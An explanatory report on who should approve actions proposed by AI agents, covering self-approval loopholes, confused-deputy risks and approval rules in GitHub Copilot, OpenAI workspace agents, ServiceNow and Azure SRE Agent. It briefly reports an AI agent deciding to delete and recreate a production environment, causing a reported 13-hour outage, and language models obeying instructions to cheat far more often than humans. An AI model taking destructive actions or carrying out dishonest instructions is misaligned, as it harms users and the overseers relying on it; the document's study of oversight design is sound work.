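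The larger difference was between human helpers and language models in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. The humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. Compliance fell the most when the instruction ended by explicitly forbidding the particular lie.

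None of these experiments included an approval step, so they do not show how often people would approve a dishonest action that their agent proposed. An approval prompt might reduce cheating, because someone who has set the dial to profit and then reads "Report 6 for a roll of 1?" can no longer claim not to know what the program is doing. That person is in much the same position as the people who had to write rules, most of whom were honest, but might still just click yes. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents, and nobody faced dismissal for cheating.

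The results show a weakness of self-approval that better approval prompts can't fully remove. A requester who wants the dishonest result will approve it, however clearly the prompt describes it. A human assistant doing the same work might have refused. A company that replaces the assistant with an agent and lets the requester approve the agent's actions may have removed the only other person who would have seen the request.

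## Should a requester's approval of their own agent's work count?

A company can guard against careless or dishonest requesters by making somebody else approve the action. Accountants and security engineers call this *separation of duties*, which means that no one person can both start and authorise a sensitive action. Companies applied the rule to payments and software changes long before they had AI agents. Agents complicate it because one person can now start an action through an agent and then approve it, while the company's records show two different names.

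### Two keys and two people

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Bank safe-deposit boxes often work this way. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock, so the principle covers honest mistakes as well as fraud.

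Somebody who holds both keys to a two-key lock can open it alone, even though the lock is working as designed. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is relevant here: a system should check every access for authority, which they say requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. If an approval system can't identify whose instruction led to an action, it can't determine whether the same person requested and approved it.

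Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, take separation of duties from ordinary business practice. They divide a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice, and authorising the payment. An employee who could do all four could order goods from a company that doesn't exist and pay for them. If a different person does each step, the fraud requires a conspiracy. An AI agent with access to the purchasing system could carry out all four steps on one employee's instruction, and giving it four separate logins would not involve a second person.

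### How one person comes to look like two

The problem is easiest to see in software development. Programmers often propose a change through a *pull request*, which shows colleagues the altered code before anyone merges it into the main version. On GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, a team can require a certain number of approvals before a merge. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

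Suppose a team requires one approval, and a programmer wants to change how an online shop calculates discounts. If she writes the code herself, GitHub records her as the author and a colleague has to approve it. She could instead give the job to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent (a different product from Microsoft's Copilot Studio). Without a special rule for agents, this would happen:

1. She describes the change to Copilot.
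2. Copilot writes the code and opens a pull request, so GitHub records Copilot as the author.
3. She approves the pull request.
4. The system compares the approver's name with the author's, finds that they differ, and counts her approval.
5. She merges the change.

The team's rule has worked as written, but only one person has seen the change. The programmer may not have meant to get around the rule, since she didn't write the code and could believe she was reviewing somebody else's work. But she is still checking the result of her own instruction, including any mistaken idea about discounts behind it.

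The same thing can happen in other departments. Suppose an employee who controls a budget tells an agent to order €6,000 of equipment. The purchasing system records the agent's account as the buyer and sends the order to the same employee for approval. A check for orders with the same buyer and approver would not flag this one.

### GitHub's answer

GitHub dealt with the reverse problem in 2022. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, could approve pull requests, so a programmer could write a change, have an automated script approve it, and merge it without another person reviewing it. GitHub added a setting that lets administrators prevent this, but it continued to count automated approvals by default to avoid breaking teams' existing workflows.

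When a user assigns an issue (a written task or bug report) to GitHub's Copilot, Copilot writes the change and creates a pull request for a human to approve. In July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* stated that where a team required approvals, the user who had assigned the issue could not approve the resulting pull request. Somebody else had to approve it before anyone could merge it.

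In later versions of the guidance, GitHub lets the requester approve the pull request but does not count that approval toward the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still included this rule in September 2026. In July 2026, GitHub's general page on required reviews still stated that requesters could not approve at all, but both versions require a second person to approve.

If the requester's approval of Copilot's work doesn't count, as many people see each change as would without the agent. A team that requires one approval expects two people to have seen each change, the author and a reviewer. If the requester's approval counted, that number would fall to one.

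Unlike the outright ban, the later version also lets requesters confirm that a change does what they wanted. The next reviewer can then concentrate on what it might break. A company could treat other pending actions the same way. In the merge example, the marketing employee would confirm that they wanted the duplicates removed, and the head of customer data would decide whether merging those 4,200 records was safe.

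GitHub also broadened the rule's wording. The July 2025 version mentioned only pull requests that began with an assigned issue, while the later version covers any pull request the user asked Copilot to create. Companies writing their own rule should probably use the broader wording, since employees can start an agent from a chat window, a form or a schedule.

The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals, and owners and administrators can still merge a pull request that nobody has approved. It can also be hard to say who the requester is. Anyone with permission to change the project can ask Copilot in a comment to revise its work, and GitHub's guidance doesn't specify whether a reviewer who does this can still give the approval that counts. Counting it seems reasonable after a small correction, because the original requester is still a second person involved, but less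 so if the reviewer has had Copilot rewrite most of the code. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to count Copilot's own review toward the required number of approvals, though this option is off by default according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*.

GitHub can apply its rule because it runs both the agent and the approval system, so it knows who gave Copilot the task. Many companies buy the two from different suppliers, and their approval system may receive only the agent's account name. In that case, someone has to make the agent send the requester's identity with every pending action. GitHub's rule is a good model for counting approvals, but its guidance gives no figures on how many faults the second reviewer catches, so it doesn't show how much the extra approval helps.

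### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Techzine's summary of that report, *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

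Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

Amazon disputed much of this. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights that a person or program uses to do a job), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied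 that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The two sides also disagree about a second event. The newspaper's sources described at least two outages, one involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to Techzine, Amazon had also said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so Amazon may accept that the incident happened and deny only that it affected AWS.

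Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has disputed later reports of new approval requirements, including sign-off by senior engineers.

In both accounts, one engineer's access was enough to interrupt a live service, so whether AI or the engineer was to blame makes little difference to choosing an approver. If the employees are right, the agent had the engineer's permissions but was not subject to the usual requirement for a second approval. If Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage by hand, that is a reason to base the requirement on the action, whether a person or an agent carries it out.

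The case is much weaker evidence about self-approval. The engineer may have approved a prompt for the deletion, or may have let Kiro work without asking for approval. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", which suggests that there was no prompt, but neither account makes this certain. If there was no prompt, the incident is not evidence of how well the engineer would have judged one.

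It is also unclear whether a colleague would have stopped the deletion. A colleague who knew that customers relied on the environment might have refused, but one who often rebuilt test environments might have thought the deletion routine. A single incident can't settle this, partly because changes that a colleague has reviewed also cause outages. Amazon knows more about what happened than any outsider, and its decision to require peer review suggests that it thought a second person would help. But it introduced peer review along with several other measures, and has published nothing that separates their effects.

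### The case against a ban

The most obvious problem with requiring a second person is that there may not be one. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend two keys only "where feasible", and they treat their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. When a design breaks one, they want somebody to check that the resulting trouble is unimportant or already handled. GitHub's exception for owners and administrators helps here, because a sole maintainer could otherwise never merge Copilot's work under a required-approval rule.

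The lack of a second approver matters less for a sole trader than for a 200-person company with a single payroll clerk, whose mistakes affect everyone else's pay. The company could ask someone else to approve the clerk's work, such as a colleague in finance who may know little about payroll but could still notice a new bank account or a doubled salary.

If nobody suitable is available, the company can check afterwards. For example, a director could review the month's payroll changes. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss "compromise recording", in which a system reliably records misuse instead of preventing it. They note that computer systems rarely use it, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. An honest clerk's mistakes are easier to find, but finding them helps only if the company can still repair them. It can correct an underpaid salary the following month, but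 may never recover money sent to a stranger's account.

Delay is a problem for larger teams too, because an agent may finish its work in minutes and then wait hours for a colleague to approve it. GitHub had the same problem with an earlier check on Copilot's work. By default, a person must click a button before automated workflows can test Copilot's code, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this delays the test results. In March 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting to skip the click "despite the risks".

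In projects that use required approvals, GitHub still requires another person's approval before the merge. A team can therefore let the agent write and test code without waiting, and have a colleague review the change only when it is about to affect everyone. Other companies could similarly let an agent find duplicate customer records, work out how to merge them and check for unpaid invoices before anybody else had to get involved.

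The third objection is that colleagues will approve each other's requests without reading them, even if they never agree to do so. Someone who will soon need a favour from a colleague has a good reason to approve that colleague's request quickly, and asking awkward questions about a colleague's work can be unpleasant.

There is little direct evidence on how common this is with AI agents. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history. The survey concerns developers' checks on code they were submitting themselves, and SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. Still, the results suggest that the second reviewer will sometimes be the first person to read what the agent wrote, while assuming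 that the requester has already read it.

Clark and Wilson had a similar worry about employees who conspire, and suggested that the computer randomly choose who performs each step. Conspirators could then get away with a fraud only if they happened to be picked together. Random selection would also disrupt any habit of exchanging favours, although the chosen colleague might know less about the system.

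Even a colleague who often approves without reading may discourage fraud, because a dishonest requester can't be sure the colleague will skip this request. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most human helpers refused to cheat fully when told to, so a colleague who does read the request may well object. The risk of being caught can't deter honest mistakes, because requesters don't know they are making them. The approver has to find those mistakes, and only experiments on two-person decisions can show how often a second reader does.

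This objection is a good reason not to assume that two approvals are twice as safe as one. It is a weaker reason for returning to self-approval, because the testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If colleagues do no better, the company will have accepted the delay for very little added safety.

### Which actions need a second person?

Much of the extra work comes from applying the rule to every action. If a team's agents propose 200 actions a day and a colleague needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours. If only ten of those actions could affect other people or would be impossible to undo, checking just those ten takes half an hour, and the colleague is more likely to read them properly.

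A company could therefore let the requester's approval count when an action affects only the requester's own work and is easy to reverse, such as reorganising drafts in a personal folder. It would require someone else's approval for the customer-record merge, which could disrupt billing, and for the €9,000 credit, which gives away the company's money. An email promising delivery by Friday would also need someone else's approval, since nobody can take the promise back once the customer has read it.

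Applied strictly, this rule would also apply to the €40 refund, so the company needs a limit below which it accepts the occasional loss. But an agent can split a €9,000 credit into 225 credits of €40 in seconds, so the limit should apply to the total for each requester and customer over a period, as well as to each action.

Whoever classifies actions by reversibility has to ask how long the repair would take and what would go wrong in the meantime. A plan to delete and recreate an environment includes the repair, yet the Cost Explorer interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Someone could undo the customer-record merge from a backup on the same afternoon, but a week later, restoring that backup would also erase a week of new orders.

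The company should classify actions before the agent starts work, with help from the people who run the affected systems. If the requester or the agent could classify an action as harmless when it came up, either could avoid the second approval.

The second approval should also lapse if the action changes. Otherwise a colleague could approve a merge of 40 records and the agent could then run it on 4,200. GitHub has an optional setting that cancels existing approvals when someone changes the code under review. Saltzer and Schroeder are similarly sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check. Their concern counts against letting a requester "approve for the session" when later actions could affect somebody else.

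## Whose approval counts when the agent uses someone else's account?

A second person's approval doesn't settle whose login the agent uses to carry out the action. A customer database has no record of who wanted a change. It checks only which account is making the change and what that account may do. The *credential holder* is the person or service account whose access rights the agent uses. (A service account belongs to a program instead of a person.)

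Suppose the marketing employee in the merge example can view customer records but can't merge them. An analyst in sales operations built the agent and connected it to the database with their own login, which allows merging. The employee is the requester and the analyst is the credential holder. If the approval prompt appears in the employee's chat, the employee is also the approver, and one click merges 4,200 records. The database accepts the change because the analyst's account is allowed to make it, and its log will probably name the analyst.

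The employee has now approved something they could not have done by hand. Nobody broke into anything, and the database applied its rules correctly.

### A program with two sources of authority

Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. Someone who lacks the program's rights leads it into using them on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

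Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file where it would write debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that folder and let it overwrite the billing records.

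Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, but no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. As a result, it used Tymshare's permission to access the file the customer had named.

Asking the customer for approval would not have helped. A customer who had just typed the billing file's name would presumably have confirmed it, but confirming it would not have given the customer any new rights. Similarly, the marketing employee's approval can confirm that the employee wanted the duplicates removed, but it can't grant the right to remove them.

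Tymshare first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", which both identify a file and grant access to it. A customer with no access to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

Few companies will rebuild their databases this way for an agent, but they can get much of the benefit by limiting the agent to the rights of the person it is working for. Workday's *Setup Considerations* describes this design for the company's personnel and finance software. In "delegate mode", an agent can do something only if the user's permissions and the agent's own list of allowed skills both cover it, whereas Tymshare's compiler needed permission from only one of its two sources. An employee who can't merge records therefore can't do it through an agent in delegate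 mode, even if someone approves the merge.

This stops people from gaining permissions they don't have, but not from misusing their own. Delegate mode also needs a user, so for scheduled background work Workday has an "ambient mode", in which the agent acts under its own account and permissions.

### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI launched a product in April 2026 in which these identities can easily belong to different people. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that one employee builds and a whole team uses, in ChatGPT or the workplace chat program Slack.

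According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder chooses between two kinds of account for each app the agent connects to. With an *end-user account*, everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves. With an *agent-owned account*, the agent uses a shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run. OpenAI recommends a service account for shared connections, but builders can use their personal accounts. It warns administrators that anyone who can use an agent connected through a personal account may be able to read data or act as the agent's creator. Administrators can control who may publish these agents.

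Write actions, which change something in the connected app, default to "Always ask". Depending on the app, the builder can change this to "Never ask" or set a rule for particular actions. In the merge example, the analyst could therefore both provide the access and decide that nobody needs to approve its use. That might be reasonable for adding a note to a customer's record, but for the merge it would let someone in sales operations waive a check that mainly protects the billing department.

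Builders can also set limits on an action, such as allowing email only to addresses at the company's own domain. These limits apply whether or not anyone approves the action, so they help when an agent uses someone else's access rights. However, they can only check the action's inputs. If the database connection supported it, the analyst could perhaps cap a merge at 50 records, but not exclude customers with unpaid invoices, because the tool call contains no billing data.

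When an agent uses an end-user account in a one-to-one ChatGPT conversation, the person chatting makes the request, holds the credentials and approves the action. They are approving their own request, but the agent is using only their own access rights. If the agent uses an agent-owned account instead, the person's approval can authorise an action that their own login would not allow.

### Who does OpenAI's agent ask outside a ChatGPT conversation?

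An agent in Slack must use shared connections for all its apps because, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains, Slack "cannot pause the run to authenticate each invoking user". Everybody in the channel therefore acts through the same account. OpenAI warns that if that account is the builder's own, other people may be able to trigger actions through it. It advises builders who share their own account to keep the agent to a trusted channel of company employees and to limit what the connection can do.

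OpenAI's security overview lists "human approval" as the default for write actions but doesn't specify who gives it in Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* covers who can call an agent and whether it replies to every relevant message, but not who sees an approval request or whose answer counts. If the request goes to whoever wrote the message, the marketing employee can approve the merge with the analyst's rights. If anyone in the channel can answer, a colleague with no connection to the task could approve it. If the request goes to the analyst who built the agent, they have to judge a mailing they may never have heard of. A company should find out who can approve by trying a harmless write action with two test accounts before connecting the agent to anything important.

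This ambiguity seems avoidable in Slack. Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*, an announcement from December 2026, describes coding agents that several people can direct in one Slack thread. The agent uses the access rights of whoever is steering it and sends approval prompts privately to that person. If a colleague takes over, the agent switches to the colleague's rights and sends the prompts to them instead. The requester and the credential holder are therefore the same person, but that person is still approving their own request. This arrangement also doesn't extend to Cursor's automations, which run on a team's shared credentials.

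A builder can schedule a workspace agent to run every week, but OpenAI also does not specify who gets the request if a scheduled run reaches a write action that needs approval. OpenAI is clearer about ordinary scheduled tasks, a separate ChatGPT feature. According to its *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, such a task "pauses until you review it", and "you" is evidently the task's owner. Sharing one of these tasks gives colleagues a copy that runs under their own accounts, so each person approves actions that use their own access.

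In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced recurring tasks that a whole team maintains. According to the notes, the connected account determines what a task can do. Several teammates can edit the instructions, so there may be no single requester, and the announcement doesn't identify an approver.

Other software can start a workspace agent through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) suggests doing this when somebody submits a form or opens a support ticket. The person who sets off the run could then be a customer, who shouldn't approve changes to the company's records. The calling program identifies itself with an access token, a kind of password issued to a particular user, but OpenAI does not make that user the approver. Its sample instructions tell the agent to "request approval"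 if an action needs it but don't specify whom to ask.

The calling program can't easily resolve this. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* lists a "suspended" status for a run that is waiting for an external action or tool, and the program gets a link to the agent's conversation. Somebody with access to the conversation can presumably answer there, but the API has no documented command for approving an action or assigning an approver. A company that wants the head of customer data to approve merges would have to build the approval request itself, or keep merges out of runs started through the API.

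### Naming the approver in advance

ServiceNow, whose software companies use to handle IT support and other internal requests, lets the builder of a workflow choose who approves an agent's work. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes a step that runs an agent inside a fixed workflow. When the agent runs in supervised mode, the software contacts the chosen "support user" to review and authorise its work, and the workflow pauses until this person responds. The support user doesn't have to be the requester, so there can be an approver even when an automatic trigger starts the run and there is no requester.

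The agent's account determines whether the support user could have done the work personally. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says that, by default, the agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity of whoever started it. A company can instead create an "AI user", an account whose rights stay the same whoever starts the agent. ServiceNow's stated reason is that an agent with an AI user can succeed where the requester's own rights would make it fail.

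This is the confused deputy's situation, but the company has chosen it. It can be a good choice, for example if staff should be able to reset one setting without getting full access to the system behind it. Safety then depends on who can start the agent and who approves what it does. ServiceNow's access lists control who can start the agent, not what it can do afterwards. When one agent starts another, ServiceNow checks the second agent's access list against the account the first is using. If that account is an AI user, the employee who made the original request may not have been allowed to start the second agent directly.

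ServiceNow tells builders to choose a support user who meets the agent's security criteria. If the agent runs as a dynamic user, the support user should have the roles needed to run it. For an agent with an AI user, meeting the security criteria may reveal little about the support user's own rights, because someone can be allowed to start the agent without having its rights. A support user could apparently approve a merge that the database would block if they tried it themselves.

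### Azure SRE Agent: approving an action and lending access

Microsoft separates permission from approval more explicitly in Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs services running on Azure, its cloud platform. ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles:

- Readers can only look at the agent's work.
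- Standard Users can chat with the agent and request actions, but can't approve them.
- Authors can build custom agents, but can't chat or approve actions.
- Administrators can do all of this and approve actions.

In Microsoft's example, an engineer with the Standard User role asks for a configuration fix, the agent drafts a plan, and a manager with the Administrator role approves it. If the engineer tried to approve the plan, the server would reject the attempt, even if the button appeared to work.

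The agent first tries each command with its own account. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the Administrator sees an "Approve action" button if that account has the necessary rights, and a "Grant permissions" button if Azure has refused the command. Clicking "Grant permissions" lets the agent try again with the Administrator's own rights, and the result names the Administrator who granted them. If those rights are also insufficient, the command fails.

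An Administrator who clicks "Approve action" needs the approver role but no personal right over the service, so they can approve a restart they couldn't perform themselves. An Administrator who clicks "Grant permissions" also lends the agent their own access, so Azure checks what that person is allowed to do. The different wording is useful because lending your access is a different decision from agreeing that a server needs restarting. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, in a long investigation the agent reuses that access for all operations in the task, not just the command on the screen, but doesn't use it for other tasks.

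The same person may be able to make a request and approve it. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator, and Microsoft documents no rule against Administrators approving their own requests. Approval therefore requires a second person only when the requester is not an Administrator.

Standard Users may also have a way around the approver. Under Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, any user can add an "allow" rule for a tool within one conversation, and the tool then runs without approval. The engineer who can't approve a restart could apparently remove the need for approval. An Administrator can block the tool, but then nobody can use it through the agent. A better fix is a hook, a check that only Administrators can create. It runs before these rules and can require approval whatever the user has allowed.

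Agents often act without approval by default when nobody has made a request. Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists "Autonomous" as the default for scheduled tasks and incident responses, although new agents start in "Review" mode, in which they ask before changing Azure services. Microsoft recommends switching to Review for incidents in production systems. Review mode covers only changes to Azure itself, so the agent can still send an email without approval unless the company adds a separate control.

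An autonomous agent must still ask when its own account lacks the right to act, because it then needs an Administrator's access. A company that wants to ensure someone is asked about restarts at 3 AM may therefore do better to deny the agent's account the right to restart than to rely on the mode setting. The Administrator who responds must personally have that right.

### Testing three rules on the customer-record merge

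These products suggest three rules for whose approval counts. The first requires approval from someone who has the right to carry out the action themselves, the second from the credential holder, and the third from someone the company has given a separate approver role. In the merge example, these rules lead to different approvers.

If approvers must personally have permission to merge records, the marketing employee can't approve the merge, because their own account can only view records. The head of customer data can if their account allows merging. So can any IT administrator with full access to the database, including one who knows nothing about the 310 customers with unpaid invoices. A finance director who understands the invoices but has no database login can't. This rule stops people from using a prompt to do what they couldn't do directly in the database, but it doesn't ensure that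 the approver can judge the merge.

It could also make access harder to control. A company that needed more approvers would have to give more people the right to merge records, and they could then merge records without the agent. The right to merge also does not show that the company trusts someone with a merge of this size. The company may have granted it so that staff could fix two or three duplicates at a time.

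Requiring the credential holder's consent protects the analyst, whose name would otherwise appear in the log beside a merge they knew nothing about. The analyst is entitled to refuse the use of their login, but that doesn't make them a good judge of whether the records are duplicates. If the agent used a service account, the company would have to name someone to give consent. If it used the requesting employee's own account, that employee would give consent.

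The timing of consent matters too. An analyst who connects a personal account and selects "Never ask" agrees in advance to actions colleagues haven't thought of yet, whereas an Azure Administrator who lends access for one task at least knows what the task is. For something as large as the merge, the agent should ask the analyst again once it has the list of records.

A separate approver role lets a company choose approvers based on who should make the decision. The company could let the head of customer data and one person in billing approve bulk merges, without letting the person in billing edit customer records. The role should cover only this kind of action. Azure's Administrator role also lets its holder manage connections and delete resources, so a company that uses it to appoint more approvers gives more people control over the agent.

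The role works only if the company gives it to suitable people and stops them from approving their own requests. It is still the best of the three bases for approval when an agent has more rights than its requester, because it separates authority over the decision from access to the database. The analyst should also have to consent while the agent uses the analyst's login. A service account would remove that requirement, and would be better anyway because the agent would keep working if the analyst left.

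For everyday requests, the company can avoid much of the problem by running the agent with the requester's own rights. The database would then reject the merge requested by the marketing employee, who would have to ask the people who manage customer data. This would be slower, but those people would hear about the merge before it happened.

A monthly clean-up of duplicates would need the approver role even more, because the agent would run on a schedule with a service account, with no requester present and no individual owning the login. Requests could go to the head of customer data, unless that person had also set up the schedule and written the agent's instructions, in which case they should go to the person in billing.

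## What can the requester's manager judge?

The requester's manager is an easy choice for the approver role because most companies already record who each employee's manager is, and software can look it up.

### How software finds the manager

Large companies keep a directory, a central list of employees' accounts that other programs consult. An employee's entry can include a manager field, which points to their manager's entry. This information often comes from the personnel department. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot HR manager update issues* covers the settings needed to copy it from Workday or SuccessFactors, two personnel systems, into Entra ID, Microsoft's directory. To route an approval, a program reads the manager field in the requester's entry and sends the request to that manager.

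Deviniti, which sells an add-on for the request-tracking program Jira, documents a typical case. When an employee files a request, such as one for a new computer, the add-on looks up the employee's manager in Microsoft's directory and makes that person the approver. If the manager leaves, the add-on switches to the new manager without anyone changing its settings. A company may have no comparable list of who is responsible for each database.

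Managers are also natural approvers because they usually control the team's budget and decide what its members work on, and employees are used to asking them about expenses and leave.

The lookup can fail, though. Nintex's *Code Fix* (2025) describes a fault in the company's workflow software that left some employees' manager fields blank, although the directory had the right names. A chief executive has no manager to look up, and neither does an agent that starts on a schedule without a requester. The field may also name the wrong person to approve the action. An employee on loan to another department's project may still have their old manager in the directory, while the project's leader knows what the agent is doing.

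### Purpose, money and side effects

In the merge example, the marketing manager knows whether the mailing is going ahead and whether cleaning up the records first is worth the effort. They also know whether this employee should be changing the customer database at all. For the €9,000 credit, the sales manager can say whether the budget covers it and whether keeping this customer is worth that much. A manager often knows more about these things than the requester does.

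But the marketing manager probably knows as little about the unpaid invoices as the employee does, and has no authority to accept a risk on the billing department's behalf. A manager who used to run billing would be an exception, but the directory doesn't show past roles.

A good manager might still ask whether anyone in billing has seen the request. The company shouldn't rely on this, because the manager has to suspect a problem before asking. It would do better to ask the manager whether the clean-up is worth doing and someone else whether the merge is safe.

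### What happens when managers review access rights

The closest evidence on managers as approvers comes from access reviews, in which managers or system owners periodically check employees' rights to use the company's software and decide which to keep. Managers should be fairly good at this, since the main question is what each employee needs for their job.

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed security practitioners to find out what makes reviewing employees' access rights hard. The difficulties they identified were the number of rights, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error, and exceptional cases. Reviewers need to know about the employees, their jobs, their current rights, and how the company's access rules have changed. Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* gives the number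 of practitioners interviewed as 19. Because the interviews were with security practitioners, they may not fully reflect how managers see the work.

The researchers then designed a new review screen and tested it against two commercial products with 340 people. The new screen made people faster in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

*Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) includes a study that Groll and colleagues first published in 2021. A European company with more than 15,000 employees ran a quarterly review of access rights in which 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the rights, removed 1.2%, and left 4.8% undecided, for reasons that included illness.

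A removal rate of 1.2% looks low beside an estimate in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024). Ten specialists interviewed for the study thought, on average, that 22.8% of access rights in medium-sized and large organisations were unnecessary. If that were true of Groll's company, its reviewers would have removed only about one unnecessary right in 18. However, the specialists were guessing about organisations in general, and two of the study's four authors worked for a company that sells access-review software. *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (Schira, 2018) points out that a very low removal rate can mean either excellent controls or tired reviewers.

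The researchers in Groll's study also looked directly for bad approvals by building software that learned from each reviewer's decisions and flagged approvals that the other reviewers would probably have refused. It flagged 33 of the 36,181 decisions about one large application, and the researchers and company experts confirmed that 30 of the 33 were mistakes. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily. The researchers had set the software to flag few cases, so 30 is a poor estimate of the total number of mistakes.

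Four of the flagged approvals concerned two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew this and had marked their other access rights for removal, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved these four. Groll also notes that a manager may not understand what a particular right lets somebody do. Approving a right is also easier than removing it, because removal can stop an employee from working.

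None of this shows how many reviewers approved rights without reading them. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when a review required a written note, a user typed question marks into every box. A company therefore can't assume that a mandatory comment field will make managers think.

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 students played the manager of a marketing department. Each student decided whether to keep or remove each of 160 access rights, half of them unnecessary, using a page that described what each team did. They took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. Judging from the reported averages, they removed roughly three-quarters of the unnecessary rights.

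The students had two advantages that a real manager would probably lack. The page told them what they needed to know, and half the items were wrong, so they had good reason to keep looking. Even so, one student approved everything and another rejected everything, apparently by leaving the preselected answers alone. Preselecting "reject" led one group to remove more rights, but they removed fewer unnecessary rights and more that employees needed than students who had no preselected answer. Pushing approvers to reject more requests doesn't help if they can't tell which ones to reject.

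### How far does this apply to an agent's action?

In some ways, a pending action is easier to judge than an access right. The request arrives soon after the employee gave the instruction, so the manager can ask the employee what it is for. The merge will happen as soon as the manager approves it, whereas an access right might never cause trouble. The manager may also see one request at a time instead of 84.

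In other ways, judging a tool call is harder than reviewing access. In an access review, the manager considers what an employee's job requires, while the right decision on a tool call may depend on how another department's system works. If the manager refuses the call, the employee may also soon ask why.

A company therefore can't use the access-review studies to estimate how often managers would catch bad actions by agents. But the studies do give it reason to worry that managers will have formal authority over agents' actions while the requester and the agent keep the real authority. The risk is greatest for actions whose effects fall outside the manager's team.

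### A senior engineer is not the same as a manager

Some companies might send a request to a more senior expert instead of the line manager. Amazon's retail division was at the centre of a dispute about such a rule in March 2026, after its website and app failed for nearly six hours. (This was separate from the Cost Explorer interruption in its cloud business.)

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, called engineers to a meeting about recent failures. His briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a series of incidents, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper reported that, under the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need engineers senior to them to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

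Amazon denied this, telling Fortune that these engineers did not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

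Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme that required two reviews before engineers could deploy changes to 335 important systems. This programme could be compatible with Amazon's denial, because it would apply to those systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. It doesn't explain the line about senior sign-off, which may have described a plan that Amazon never carried out.

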